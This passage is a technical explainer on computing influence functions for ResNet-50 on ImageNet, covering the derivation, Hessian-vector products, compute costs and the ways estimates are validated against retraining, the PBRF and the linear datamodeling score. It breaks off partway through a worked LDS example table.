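# Influence functions on ImageNet-scale models: cost, Hessian approximation and hyperparameters

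## What an influence function computes, and why ImageNet makes it hard

An influence function estimates, without retraining, how a model's prediction would change if one training example were left out. It is a method of training data attribution, which scores each training example by its effect on a given model output. For an image classifier, the output is usually the loss (a measure of error, defined below) on a query image, the image whose prediction is being traced back to the training data.

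The direct way to get such a score is leave-one-out retraining, which means deleting the example, training again, and measuring the change in the output. Scoring every ImageNet training image this way would take about 1.28 million training runs. An influence function needs only the trained model and its first and second derivatives.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd data points can distort a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, trace them to Jaeckel's infinitesimal jackknife of 1972 and to papers by Cook from 1977 onward. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, credit Hampel (1974). The early problems were tiny, such as the one Cook and Weisberg worked on in 1980, with 24 examples and 10 parameters.

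Koh and Liang brought influence functions into deep learning, using ImageNet pictures of only dogs and fish, with 900 training images of each. They trained only the top layer of an existing network, which amounts to logistic regression, where the theory holds. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, later applied the method to a whole network trained on the whole dataset. They named the computation needed for retraining, the solver's settings, non-convexity and incomplete convergence as the obstacles.

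### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A classifier has a list of $p$ adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. For a training example $z$ (an image with its label), the loss $L(z,\theta)$ is a number that is small when the model gives the correct label a high probability. Training adjusts $\theta$ to make the average loss over all $n$ training examples small:

$$R(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(z_i,\theta).$$

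The gradient $\nabla R(\theta)$ is the list of $p$ slopes of this average, one for each parameter. At a minimum every slope is zero. The Hessian $H$ is the $p\times p$ matrix of second derivatives, which describes the curvature of the loss. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which the slope for parameter $i$ changes as parameter $j$ changes.

The eigenvectors of $H$ are directions in parameter space that multiplication by $H$ only stretches, shrinks or reverses. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue, and it equals the curvature of the loss along that direction. If the eigenvalue is large and positive, the loss curves steeply upward; if it is zero, the loss has no curvature; and if it is negative, the loss curves downward. $H$ is symmetric because the order of the two derivatives doesn't matter. It has an inverse $H^{-1}$ only if none of its eigenvalues is zero.

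### The derivation

Rather than deleting the example $z$ outright, give it a little extra weight $\epsilon$ and ask where the minimum goes:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\; R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta).$$

With $\epsilon=0$ this is the trained model $\hat\theta$. With $\epsilon=-1/n$ the extra term exactly cancels the share of $z$ in the average, so $z$ is gone. (The remaining sum still has $n$ rather than $n-1$ underneath it, but a constant factor does not move a minimum.)

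At the new minimum the gradient of the reweighted loss is zero:

$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0.$$

This equation holds for every small $\epsilon$, so one can differentiate both sides with respect to $\epsilon$. The first term changes only because the parameters move, and contributes $H\,\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}$. The second contributes $\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$, plus a part that still carries a factor of $\epsilon$ and vanishes at $\epsilon=0$. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives

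$$\frac{d\hat\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}\Big|_{\epsilon=0}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

That is the influence of $z$ on the parameters. To get from there to a query image $q$, apply the chain rule: the change in the query's loss is the query's own gradient times the change in the parameters. Removal means $\epsilon=-1/n$, and the two minus signs cancel:

$$L(q,\hat\theta_{-z})-L(q,\hat\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\hat\theta).$$

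Here $\hat\theta_{-z}$ stands for the parameters trained without $z$. If the right-hand side is positive, removing $z$ raises the loss on the query, so $z$ was helpful for that prediction. If it is negative, $z$ was harmful. The factor $1/n$ is the weight of one example in the average. It is the same for every training image, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it is needed to predict the actual change in loss.

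Conventions for the sign differ, and mixing them up swaps helpful with harmful. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, report the derivative with respect to $\epsilon$, minus sign included, so that a positive score marks a harmful example. The tutorial *Influence Functions and the Hessian Estimation* drops the minus sign, and a positive score there marks a helpful one. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, weight the example down instead of up, which flips the derivative again. Basu and colleagues seem to have slipped on this: they keep the minus sign in the derivative and then describe that quantity divided by $n$ as the change on removal, which has the wrong sign. (They report positive correlations with retraining, so presumably only the sentence is off.)

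Without the Hessian, the score would be a plain dot product between two gradients, large when the query and the training image would move the parameters the same way. The inverse Hessian reweights that comparison direction by direction. If $u_k$ are the eigenvectors (of length one) and $\lambda_k$ the eigenvalues, then

$$\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)=\sum_{k}\frac{\big(u_k^{\top}\nabla L(q)\big)\big(u_k^{\top}\nabla L(z)\big)}{\lambda_k}.$$

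Agreement between the training and test gradients counts much more along directions where the loss is flat than along steep ones, where the other training examples keep the parameters from moving far.

Koh and Liang tested how much the inverse Hessian matters on a logistic regression that classifies handwritten 1s and 7s. When they left it out, every training image with the query's label came out as helpful and every other image as harmful, because pixel values are never negative and so the dot product of two images isn't either. When they included it, many images with the query's label came out as harmful. Their formula also gives more influence to images on which the model has a high loss, so outliers can dominate.

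### A worked example with four numbers

For example, a model could be a single number $\theta$, fitted to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with loss $\frac12(\theta-x)^2$. The average loss is smallest at the mean, so $\hat\theta=4$. The gradient for the example 10 is $4-10=-6$, and the Hessian is 1. The estimated change in $\theta$ on removing 10 is therefore $\frac14\times 1\times(-6)=-1.5$, which takes the fit from 4 to 2.5, whereas refitting to 1, 2 and 3 gives their mean, 2.

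The gap comes from the part of the derivation that vanished at $\epsilon=0$. Removing the example 10 removes a quarter of the curvature as well as a quarter of the loss, but the formula still uses the full Hessian. Correcting for this means dividing by $1-\frac14$ instead of 1, which gives the exact change, $-1.5/0.75=-2$. For a mean of $n$ numbers, the prediction is always $(n-1)/n$ times the true change. With a thousand copies of each of the four numbers, removing a single 10 moves the mean by $-6/3999$, and the formula gives $-6/4000$.

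For the mean, where every example contributes equally to the curvature of the loss, this error would be less than one part in a million at the size of ImageNet. But in a model with millions of parameters, one unusual image may supply most of the curvature along some direction, and removing it would then change the Hessian in that direction by much more than $1/n$.

Estimating the change in a query's loss adds another error. For the query 1, the gradient is $4-1=3$ and the predicted change in loss is $\frac14\times3\times(-6)=-4.5$, against a true change of $-4$. For the query 3, the predicted change is $-1.5$, which is impossible because the loss starts at 0.5 and cannot go negative. The true change is zero, because the fit moves from one above the query to one below it. A straight-line approximation does not account for the loss rising again once the fit passes the query. With a large $n$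 the fit hardly moves, so this error shrinks too.

### The assumptions, and where deep networks break them

The derivation assumes that $\hat\theta$ is a strict minimum of a twice-differentiable loss, that the Hessian there is invertible, and that removing an example causes only a small change. These assumptions hold or nearly hold for L2-regularized logistic regression, and Koh and Liang found that predicted and actual changes matched closely for such a model on MNIST, with 55,000 training images. In a deep network, the trained parameters are not at a strict minimum, the Hessian is not invertible, and the loss is, strictly speaking, not twice-differentiable.

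The first assumption to fail is that only one set of parameters minimizes the loss. Suppose the one-number model above had two parameters $a$ and $b$ and used only their sum. Then every pair with $a+b=4$ would fit equally well, and the Hessian would have eigenvalues 2 and 0, so it would have no inverse. A network with more parameters than training examples typically has the same problem on a much larger scale. Bae and colleagues point out that such networks have many equally good solutions, and that the solution training reaches depends on the starting point and the details of the optimizer. The phrase "the model trained without this image" therefore does not refer to a single set of parameters.

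Most networks also stop short of any minimum, since people end training early to save money or to avoid overfitting. Basu and colleagues measured the length of the gradient for their own trained ImageNet network and for a standard pretrained one, and got 20.18 and 15.89, where a true minimum would give zero. They consider these values fairly small for a model with 25.5 million parameters. Still, the derivation set $\nabla R(\hat\theta)$ to zero, and if it is not zero the change in the parameters is closer to

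$$-H^{-1}\big[\nabla R(\hat\theta)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)\big].$$

The extra term is the step that would bring training nearer to completion. It does not depend on $z$ and has no factor of $1/n$, so it can easily be larger than the effect of one image. Retraining includes this term, but the influence formula leaves it out. Bae and colleagues argue that the formula may be more useful than retraining in that case, because someone asking about one image is not interested in the benefits of longer training.

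Away from a minimum, the Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues. In the sum over eigenvectors above, a negative $\lambda_k$ reverses the sign of that direction's contribution, and an eigenvalue close to zero makes the contribution very large. The usual fixes are to add a positive number to every eigenvalue (damping) and to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which has no negative eigenvalues. Koh and Liang used damping alone on a small convolutional network that had not converged, and the predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86 on the 100 most influential training images. This is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters, about one ten-thousandth as many as a common ImageNet model.

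Missing second derivatives are probably the smallest of these problems. Many networks use ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so they have a corner at zero, where the second derivative doesn't exist. Koh and Liang tested a simpler model whose loss has the same kind of corner, a linear support vector machine. Without any smoothing, the formula greatly overstated the influence of individual examples. When they smoothed the corner for the influence calculation only, keeping the same trained weights, the correlation between the estimates and the results of retraining rose to 0.95.

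Removing one image out of 1.28 million fits the assumption of a small change, but removing thousands at once may not. Koh and Liang left the influence of whole subpopulations as an open question.

### The size of ImageNet and ResNet-50

The name ImageNet refers to two datasets that people often confuse, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023). The full collection has 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Research on classifiers nearly always uses the subset from an annual competition. ImageNet's download page lists 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images for this subset. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images, according to the ImageNet competition page.

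The usual network for this work is ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers. The documentation of PyTorch's *resnet50* gives it 25,557,032 parameters, which is about 20 for every training image. By present standards it is a small model, and Grosse and colleagues have computed influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Even so, the formula is hopeless for ResNet-50 if one takes it literally:

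| Object | Numbers to store | Size at 4 bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 102 megabytes |
| The gradients of all training images | 3.3 × 10¹³ | 131 terabytes |
| The dense Hessian | 6.5 × 10¹⁴ | 2.6 petabytes |

The Hessian is symmetric, so only half of it is needed, but this does not help much. According to Zhu and Cangelosi, with $n$ training examples and $p$ parameters, forming the matrix takes on the order of $np^2$ operations and inverting it takes on the order of $p^3$. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, that is roughly $8\times10^{20}$ operations to form it and $1.7\times10^{22}$ to invert it.

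### Hessian-vector products

Nobody needs the matrix itself, though. The formula uses only $H^{-1}$ applied to a gradient, the inverse-Hessian-vector product (iHVP), and one can compute that from ordinary products of $H$ with a vector. Those are cheap, because the Hessian describes how the gradient changes:

$$Hv=\frac{d}{dt}\nabla R(\theta+tv)\Big|_{t=0}.$$

$Hv$ is the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction $v$. Automatic differentiation software can compute it by taking the gradient of the loss, forming its dot product with $v$, and taking the gradient of the resulting number. This gives $Hv$ exactly and requires storing only a few vectors of length $p$ and the network's intermediate values. Pearlmutter published this method in 1994.

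ICLR Blogposts, the blog track of a machine-learning conference, published timings of Hessian-vector products on a ResNet-34 (a smaller relative of ResNet-50) and two transformers. One Hessian-vector product took two to three times as long as one gradient on all three networks with the library JAX, and four to five times as long on the two transformers with PyTorch.

Iterative methods use products with $H$ to approximate the iHVP, the vector $s$ that satisfies $Hs=\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$, by repeatedly improving a guess. The standard one, conjugate gradients, minimizes $\frac12 s^{\top}Hs-\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)^{\top}s$, whose gradient is zero when $s$ solves that equation. If $H$ has a negative eigenvalue, this expression has no minimum and the method breaks down. Each step takes one product with $H$. An exact answer may need as many steps as there are parameters, but a good approximation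 usually takes far fewer.

Even a few steps of conjugate gradients take a lot of compute on ImageNet, because each full product with $H$ runs through all 1.28 million images. Basu and colleagues put two passes over the data at about 5% of their original training time, so the whole training took about 40 passes. If a Hessian-vector product takes as much compute as two to three gradients, 20 steps of conjugate gradients for a single query take at least as much as training the network. This is why Koh and Liang preferred LiSSA, a stochastic solver that uses only one image or a small batch at each step.

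### One solve per query

The formula has three factors, the query's gradient, the inverse Hessian and the training image's gradient, and one is free to choose which pair to multiply first. $H$ is symmetric, so its inverse is too, and therefore

$$\nabla L(q)^{\top}\big(H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\big)=\big(H^{-1}\nabla L(q)\big)^{\top}\nabla L(z).$$

The left-hand grouping calls for a solve for every training image, 1.28 million of them. The right-hand grouping needs a single solve, for the query, and its result works for every training image. Koh and Liang's recipe follows from this:

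1. Compute the query's gradient and solve for $s_q=H^{-1}\nabla L(q,\hat\theta)$.
2. Go through the training set, compute each image's gradient, and take its dot product with $s_q$. Divided by $n$, that is the estimated change in the query's loss if the image were removed.

Retraining without one training image shows that image's effect on any number of queries, whereas one Hessian solve gives the effect of all training images on one query. The solve is therefore much more efficient for explaining a handful of predictions. Because the Hessian is symmetric, someone who wants to know how one suspect training image affects all 50,000 validation images can also solve once using the training image's gradient, then take dot products of the result with the validation gradients.

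The second stage requires a separate gradient for each of the 1.28 million images, whereas ordinary training needs only the average over a batch. Each new query requires the same gradients again. Storing them takes the 131 terabytes listed in the table, and recomputing them takes another pass over ImageNet for every query, unless the queries are processed in groups. Each $s_q$ takes up only 102 megabytes, so 50 of them fit into about 5 gigabytes, and the program can use each training gradient for all 50 queries before discarding it. Grosse and colleagues share the gradient computation among dozens of queries in this way.

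## What an estimate is checked against

An influence function predicts the result of leave-one-out retraining, so the most direct check is to retrain and compare. On ImageNet, this takes too much compute to do for more than a few images, so researchers have developed references that need less. These references don't all measure the same thing, and an estimate can agree closely with one and not at all with another.

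### The cost of retraining

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet many times. According to their *Supplemental Material for "What Neural Networks Memorize and Why"*, each model trained for 100 epochs (passes over the training data), at about half an hour per epoch on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs. One model therefore takes about 400 GPU-hours. Retraining the model once for each of the 1.28 million images, with that image left out, would take about 510 million GPU-hours, or 58,000 years on a single GPU. Newer chips are much faster than the P100, which dates from 2016, but even with a hundredfold speedup it would take almost 600 years.

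One run per image is not enough either, because the outcome of training varies with the random starting point and the order of the images. Estimating how much an image changes the probability that the network labels a query correctly, with a standard error of $\sigma$, takes on the order of $1/\sigma^2$ runs per image. With $\sigma=0.1$, that is about a hundred runs per image, or 128 million for all of ImageNet.

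Researchers usually save compute with warm-start retraining, in which they remove the image and train a little longer from the finished parameters instead of starting from random ones. Koh and Liang did this, and Basu and colleagues followed them. On ImageNet, Basu and colleagues retrained for two epochs, so their 100 retrainings took about as much compute as five full training runs. To justify the shortcut, they compared it with cold-start retraining (from scratch) and found that both ended at similar parameters and gave similar correlations with the influence estimates.

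### Two thousand models on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang avoided the cost by changing the question slightly. They trained 2,000 ResNet-50s, each on a random 70% of ImageNet, so that any given training image was in about 1,400 of the subsets and missing from about 600. The influence of $z$ on a query $q$ is then a difference between two proportions:

$$\Pr[\,q \text{ labeled correctly}\mid z \text{ in the subset}\,]-\Pr[\,q \text{ labeled correctly}\mid z \text{ not in the subset}\,].$$

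The same models are used for every training image and every query, so the number of runs no longer depends on $n$. The 70% subset size is a compromise, since larger subsets are closer to the full dataset but leave fewer models trained without a given image. Training all the models took up to 800,000 GPU-hours at the rate above. The results are free to download from *ImageNet Pre-computed Memorization and Influence Value Estimates*, so nobody needs to repeat the training.

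How small an effect can 2,000 models resolve? For a query that the models get right half the time, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{1400}+\frac{0.25}{600}}\approx 0.024,$$

and it is smaller for queries that they nearly always get right or nearly always get wrong. For a single pair of images chosen in advance, an effect of 0.1 would therefore be easy to see. But ImageNet has about 64 million pairs of a training image and a validation image from the same class, and the largest of 64 million noise values is not small. In the worst case, where every query is a coin flip, chance alone would push about 1,300 of these pairs past 0.10, and hardly any past 0.15.

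Feldman and Zhang chose their threshold of 0.15 on more empirical grounds. On CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), two separate sets of 2,000 models gave 1,095 and 1,062 pairs above 0.15, and about 82% of the pairs from each set also appeared in the other. They also required the networks to have memorized the training image, meaning that including it in the training subset raises the chance of labeling it correctly by at least 0.25.

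On ImageNet, 1,641 pairs passed. They involve 1,462 of the 50,000 validation images, and 1,298 of those have just one influential training image. Effects above 0.4 nearly always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken together. No pair passed for the other 97% of validation images, presumably because their predictions rest on many training images with small effects. The pairs are still a useful check, because a working influence function should rank the training image of a known pair near the top for that validation image. But the pairs can't show whether it ranks weaker influences correctly.

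Averaging over subsets also changes the quantity being measured. If a training image has one near-duplicate, and either copy is enough for the model to get a certain query right, removing one copy from the full dataset doesn't affect that query. But a random 70% subset lacks the duplicate about 30% of the time, and then the model gets the query right only if the subset includes the original image. The estimator therefore credits the image with about 30% of the effect of having at least one copy. That may well be the better explanation of the prediction, but it isn't what leave-one-out retraining measures.

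Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut whose failure matters for influence functions. They trained a ResNet-50 once on all of CIFAR-100, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained only that layer on 4,000 random subsets. This was 720 times faster than full retraining, but it found only 38 memorized training images, compared with 18,099. It also found 457 pairs with an influence above 0.15, but in most of them the two images looked nothing alike. The frozen layers had already learned from every image, including those left out when the last layer was retrained.

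An influence function restricted to the last layer estimates the effect of retraining that layer on fixed features, so even a perfect estimate would miss the effect of changes to the features. Koh and Liang used only the last layer in their experiment with dogs and fish. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), *TRAK*, did the same for their influence-function baseline because the solver diverged or ran out of memory when they included more layers.

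### Weight decay, depth and width on small networks

Basu and colleagues began with a problem small enough to compute the exact Hessian. They used Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers, each described by four measurements, and trained a network with one hidden layer of five units to convergence. They used the test flower with the highest loss as the query and, for the most influential sixth of the training flowers, compared the estimates with the results of warm-start retraining. They report Pearson correlation, which measures how close the points come to a straight line, and Spearman correlation, which does the same for their ranks.

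The Spearman correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Weight decay adds a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters to the training loss. This adds the same positive number to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, so even flat directions get some curvature, and the trained network comes closer to the strict minimum that the derivation assumes. Without the penalty, the Hessian had no inverse, and computing the estimates required a damping of 0.001.

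Influence estimates were worse for larger networks. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the Spearman correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to 8 also lowered it considerably. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, and beyond a depth of five the formula became much worse at predicting how far the parameters would move. The researchers suspect that the high curvature is partly responsible. Replacing the exact Hessian with the stochastic solver lowered the correlations only slightly, so the solver was not the main problem here.

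They then moved to networks too large for an exact Hessian, trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10 (small color photographs in ten classes), and retrained without each of the top 40 training images. These are the Spearman correlations for the query with the highest loss:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
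| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, weight decay helped every network. On CIFAR-10, VGG13, VGG14 and ResNet-18 did better without it, so the Iris result is not a general rule. Every network used the same decay of 0.001, although the paper says that different networks may need different values. With 40 images per cell, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.16, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

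The correlation also depends on the query. For ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, it is 0.36 for the query with the highest loss and 0.09 for one with a median loss. For the small CNN on a tenth of MNIST, it ranges from 0.38 to 0.92 across queries.

### The ImageNet test

For ImageNet, Basu and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with a fast recipe from a speed competition, which starts with small images and uses half-precision arithmetic. It reached a top-5 accuracy of 92.302%, the share of images whose correct label was among the network's five best guesses. They picked two query images at random, a kit fox with a fairly high loss of 2.634 and a gila monster with a loss of 0.081. For each query, they computed the influence of every training image and took the 50 with the highest scores. Then they removed these one at a time, trained for two more epochs, and compared the change in the query's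 loss with the estimate.

All Pearson and Spearman correlations were below 0.15 for both queries. The images looked more reasonable than you would expect from such low correlations. The top 25 for the kit fox included a red wolf, a basenji and a dingo, but also an iguana and an African elephant. Those for the gila monster included a banded gecko and a fire salamander, but also a stingray and a coral fungus.

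They suspected the retraining as much as the estimates, so they trained the original network for two more epochs with nothing removed. Top-5 accuracy rose by only 0.034 percentage points, but the loss on one query fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. They don't say which query was which, but the gila monster's loss was only 0.081 and cannot go below zero, so the loss that fell must be the kit fox's. Removing one image changes its weight in the average loss by less than a millionth, and a change of 0.679 from further training alone could easily hide the effect of that removal.

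Adding a constant to every measurement leaves a correlation unchanged, so the correlation would not suffer if two more epochs lowered the kit fox's loss by exactly 0.679 in all 50 retrainings. What weakens it is the part of the change that differs between runs for reasons unrelated to the removed image, such as the order of the data. Basu and colleagues saw high variability among the retraining results, but they report only one run with nothing removed. Several such runs with different random seeds would have shown how much of the variability was noise.

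Without that number, noisy measurements and bad estimates look alike. Suppose the estimates were perfect, and that the noise in retraining had a standard deviation $k$ times that of the true effects. The expected correlation would then be

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+k^2}}.$$

With $k=7$ this is 0.14. So worthless estimates would have produced the ImageNet result, but a perfect influence function could also have produced it if the noise was about seven times as large as the differences between the images. That much noise seems entirely possible when each image has a weight of less than a millionth.

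The sample of 50 images is also small, so a measured correlation of 0.15 is compatible with a true correlation between about −0.13 and 0.41.

Another problem is that all 50 images came from the very top of a ranking of 1.28 million. The experiment therefore tested whether the estimates could order highly ranked images correctly, but not whether these images matter more than ordinary ones, which most users would want to know first. Retraining without 50 randomly chosen images as well would have answered that. On the small MNIST network, Basu and colleagues did compare two parts of the ranking, and found much lower correlations for images at the 30th percentile of influence than for the top 100. But they computed the correlations separately for each group, so this also tested only the order within a group.

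Finally, the ImageNet appendix gives no values for the solver's scaling and damping, although the paper lists choosing them among the difficulties at this scale. Without these values, one can't tell whether the solver was far from the right answer. The experiment shows only that one set of influence estimates, with unknown settings, did not agree with one noisy kind of retraining. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images instead of single ones, so that the effects stand out from the noise.

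### Doubts about the validation procedure

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argue that influence functions may appear fragile because of how people test them. They repeated the Iris experiments 50 times for each network and found no significant effect of width or depth on the Spearman correlation. They attribute the earlier result to a lack of repetition and statistical testing.

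This is only partly convincing, because the experiment was different. Epifano and colleagues retrained only the top layer and computed influence only for its parameters. In their depth experiment, every hidden layer had five units, so the part being tested was always a five-input classifier, and depth was unlikely to have mattered much. Their result for width is better evidence, because a wider hidden layer makes the top layer larger. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, their results were similar to those of Basu and colleagues. The correlation was significant only for a small fully connected network on MNIST, and it fell sharply for larger networks.

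They also object to Spearman correlation as a measure. They show an Iris example where the estimated and true changes in loss match apart from their scale, and an MNIST example where they differ greatly, yet both have a Spearman correlation of about 0.85 in absolute value. The order of the estimates is enough for listing the most influential images, but predicting how much the loss would change also requires their sizes.

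Their most important criticism concerns warm starts. When they plotted the query's loss during retraining, it settled smoothly on Iris but made sharp jumps on MNIST, which they interpreted as the network leaving its original minimum. An influence function describes what happens close to the trained parameters, so in that case retraining doesn't measure what the function estimates.

Epifano and colleagues also note that $1/n$ is about 0.0066 on Iris and 0.000016 on MNIST, and suggest that a first-order approximation may lack the resolution for such small changes. This seems backwards, because a first-order approximation gets better as the change gets smaller, while the effect being measured by retraining becomes harder to detect in the same amount of noise. They say they could not determine exactly where or why the procedures break down. They conclude that poor agreement in such tests is not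 evidence that influence functions are wrong, which is fair, but it doesn't support their accuracy either.

### The proximal Bregman response function

Bae and colleagues went further and measured where the disagreement comes from. They split the difference between cold-start retraining and an influence estimate into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap: retraining from the trained parameters can end at a different solution from retraining from scratch.
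2. The proximity gap: damping has the same effect as a penalty on moving away from the trained parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
3. The non-convergence gap: retraining also carries on with the unfinished training.
4. The linearization error: the formula follows a straight line where the true response is curved.
5. The solver error: the solver stops before it reaches the exact iHVP.

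Bae and colleagues measured the three gaps and two errors by going from cold-start retraining to the influence estimate one change at a time and recording how far the network's outputs moved at each step. The gaps accounted for most of the difference. For most networks, the linearization and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. The paper calls only these two "errors" because the gaps are differences in what is being estimated, and an influence function may estimate its own target well.

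The proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) puts that question in a form that one can compute by ordinary training. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters where training stopped, $f_i(\theta)$ the network's outputs for training image $i$, and $\ell_i$ the loss as a function of those outputs. For a removed image $z$, the PBRF gives the parameters

$$\arg\min_\theta\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}D_i\big(f_i(\theta),f_i(\theta^s)\big)\;-\;\frac1n L(z,\theta)\;+\;\frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2 .$$

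The sum replaces the training loss. Each $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the gap between the loss and its tangent at the old outputs:

$$D_i(y,y^s)=\ell_i(y)-\ell_i(y^s)-\nabla \ell_i(y^s)^{\top}(y-y^s).$$

$D_i$ is zero if the outputs have not changed, and it is never negative if the loss is convex in the outputs, as the usual losses are. For a classifier's cross-entropy loss, the true label drops out, and $D_i$ measures how far the new predicted probabilities are from the old ones. With two classes, suppose the trained network gives the correct one a probability of 0.9. Moving to 0.8 makes $D_i$ 0.037, and moving to 0.95 makes it 0.021, even though 0.95 is the better prediction. Simply training longer therefore cannot lower $D_i$ below its starting value of zero, which is how the PBRF removes the non-convergence gap.

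The term $-\frac1n L(z,\theta)$ lowers the objective as the loss on the removed image rises, and $\frac1n$ is the weight that image had in training. The last term keeps the parameters near $\theta^s$, where $\lambda$ is the damping.

If no image is removed, the middle term disappears and $\theta^s$ is the exact minimum, whether or not training had converged. To get back to the influence function, treat the outputs as linear in the parameters and the divergences as quadratic. Setting the gradient to zero then gives

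$$(G+\lambda I)(\theta-\theta^s)=\frac1n\nabla L(z,\theta^s),$$

where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian and $I$ the identity matrix. Solving for $\theta-\theta^s$ yields the usual formula with damping. An influence function is thus a first-order approximation to the PBRF even when it is a poor approximation to retraining.

To see how well this works in practice, Bae and colleagues trained five kinds of network on a tenth of MNIST and deleted a random training image, 20 times for each network. They correlated the influence estimates of the change in test loss with the results of cold-start retraining, warm-start retraining and the PBRF. The results were:

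| Compared with | Fully connected | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start, Pearson | −0.55 | −0.19 | −0.16 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Cold start, Spearman | 0.01 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Warm start, Pearson | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| Warm start, Spearman | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.51 | 0.09 |
| PBRF, Pearson | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| PBRF, Spearman | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

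With 20 deletions, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.23, so most of the correlations with retraining are hard to tell from zero. The correlations with the PBRF are clearly not zero. LeNet's Spearman correlation with the PBRF (0.52) is much lower than its Pearson correlation (0.93), probably because a few deletions had much larger effects than the rest. For the fully connected network, the estimates had a Pearson correlation of −0.55 with cold-start retraining and 0.22 with warm-start retraining, so the two kinds of retraining must have given quite different results. This casts doubt on the claim by Basu and colleagues that warm starts are a good substitute for training from scratch.

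All of these experiments are far smaller than ImageNet scale. Bae and colleagues also found that removing a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearization error and widened the warm-start gap. Removing groups of images, as Basu and colleagues suggested, therefore makes the effect easier to measure but the formula less accurate.

One objection to using the PBRF as a check is that it does not show what would have happened if the image had never been in the dataset, which is what people usually mean when they ask whether an image caused a prediction. The influence function is a first-order approximation to the PBRF, with the same starting point and damping, so agreement between them shows only that the linear approximation and the solver are good enough. An image that changed the course of training early on might matter a great deal to the final network, but the PBRF would miss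 this because it starts from the end of training.

An estimate can also match the PBRF closely but have little to do with retraining. If $\lambda$ is very large, the PBRF moves the parameters only a tiny step along the gradient of the removed image's loss. The influence function predicts that same step, so the two agree almost perfectly. In the experiments on a fully connected network, more damping reduced both the linearization error and the solver error but widened the proximity gap. A high correlation with the PBRF is therefore little evidence of a useful estimate unless there is a separate reason to think the damping is sensible.

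Bae and colleagues accept that the PBRF may not match retraining, but argue that the common uses of influence functions, such as finding mislabeled images, don't require an exact match. This defense is reasonable for those uses, where one can check the results directly, but weaker for explanations. The PBRF is the better reference for developing a solver, because it leaves out sources of disagreement that no solver can remove.

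### The linear datamodeling score

Park and colleagues went back to retraining, but gave up on measuring single images. Their linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests whether the scores can predict the outputs of networks trained on random subsets of the data. Let $\tau_i$ be the score of training image $i$ for a query $q$, and let $f(q,S)$ be the output for that query after training on the subset $S$. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the scores of the images in it. For $m$ random subsets of equal size,

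$$\text{LDS}(q)=\rho\Big(\big[f(q,S_1),\dots,f(q,S_m)\big],\;\Big[\sum_{i\in S_1}\tau_i,\;\dots,\;\sum_{i\in S_m}\tau_i\Big]\Big),$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. The LDS of a method is the average over many queries. For the output, Park and colleagues use $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so a positive score marks a helpful image.

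As a small example, take four training images A, B, C and D with scores of 4, 2, 1 and −2. There are six ways to choose half of them:

| Subset | Sum of scores | Output after training | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 6 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C | 5 | 2.4 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C | 3 | 0.7 | 3 | 4 |
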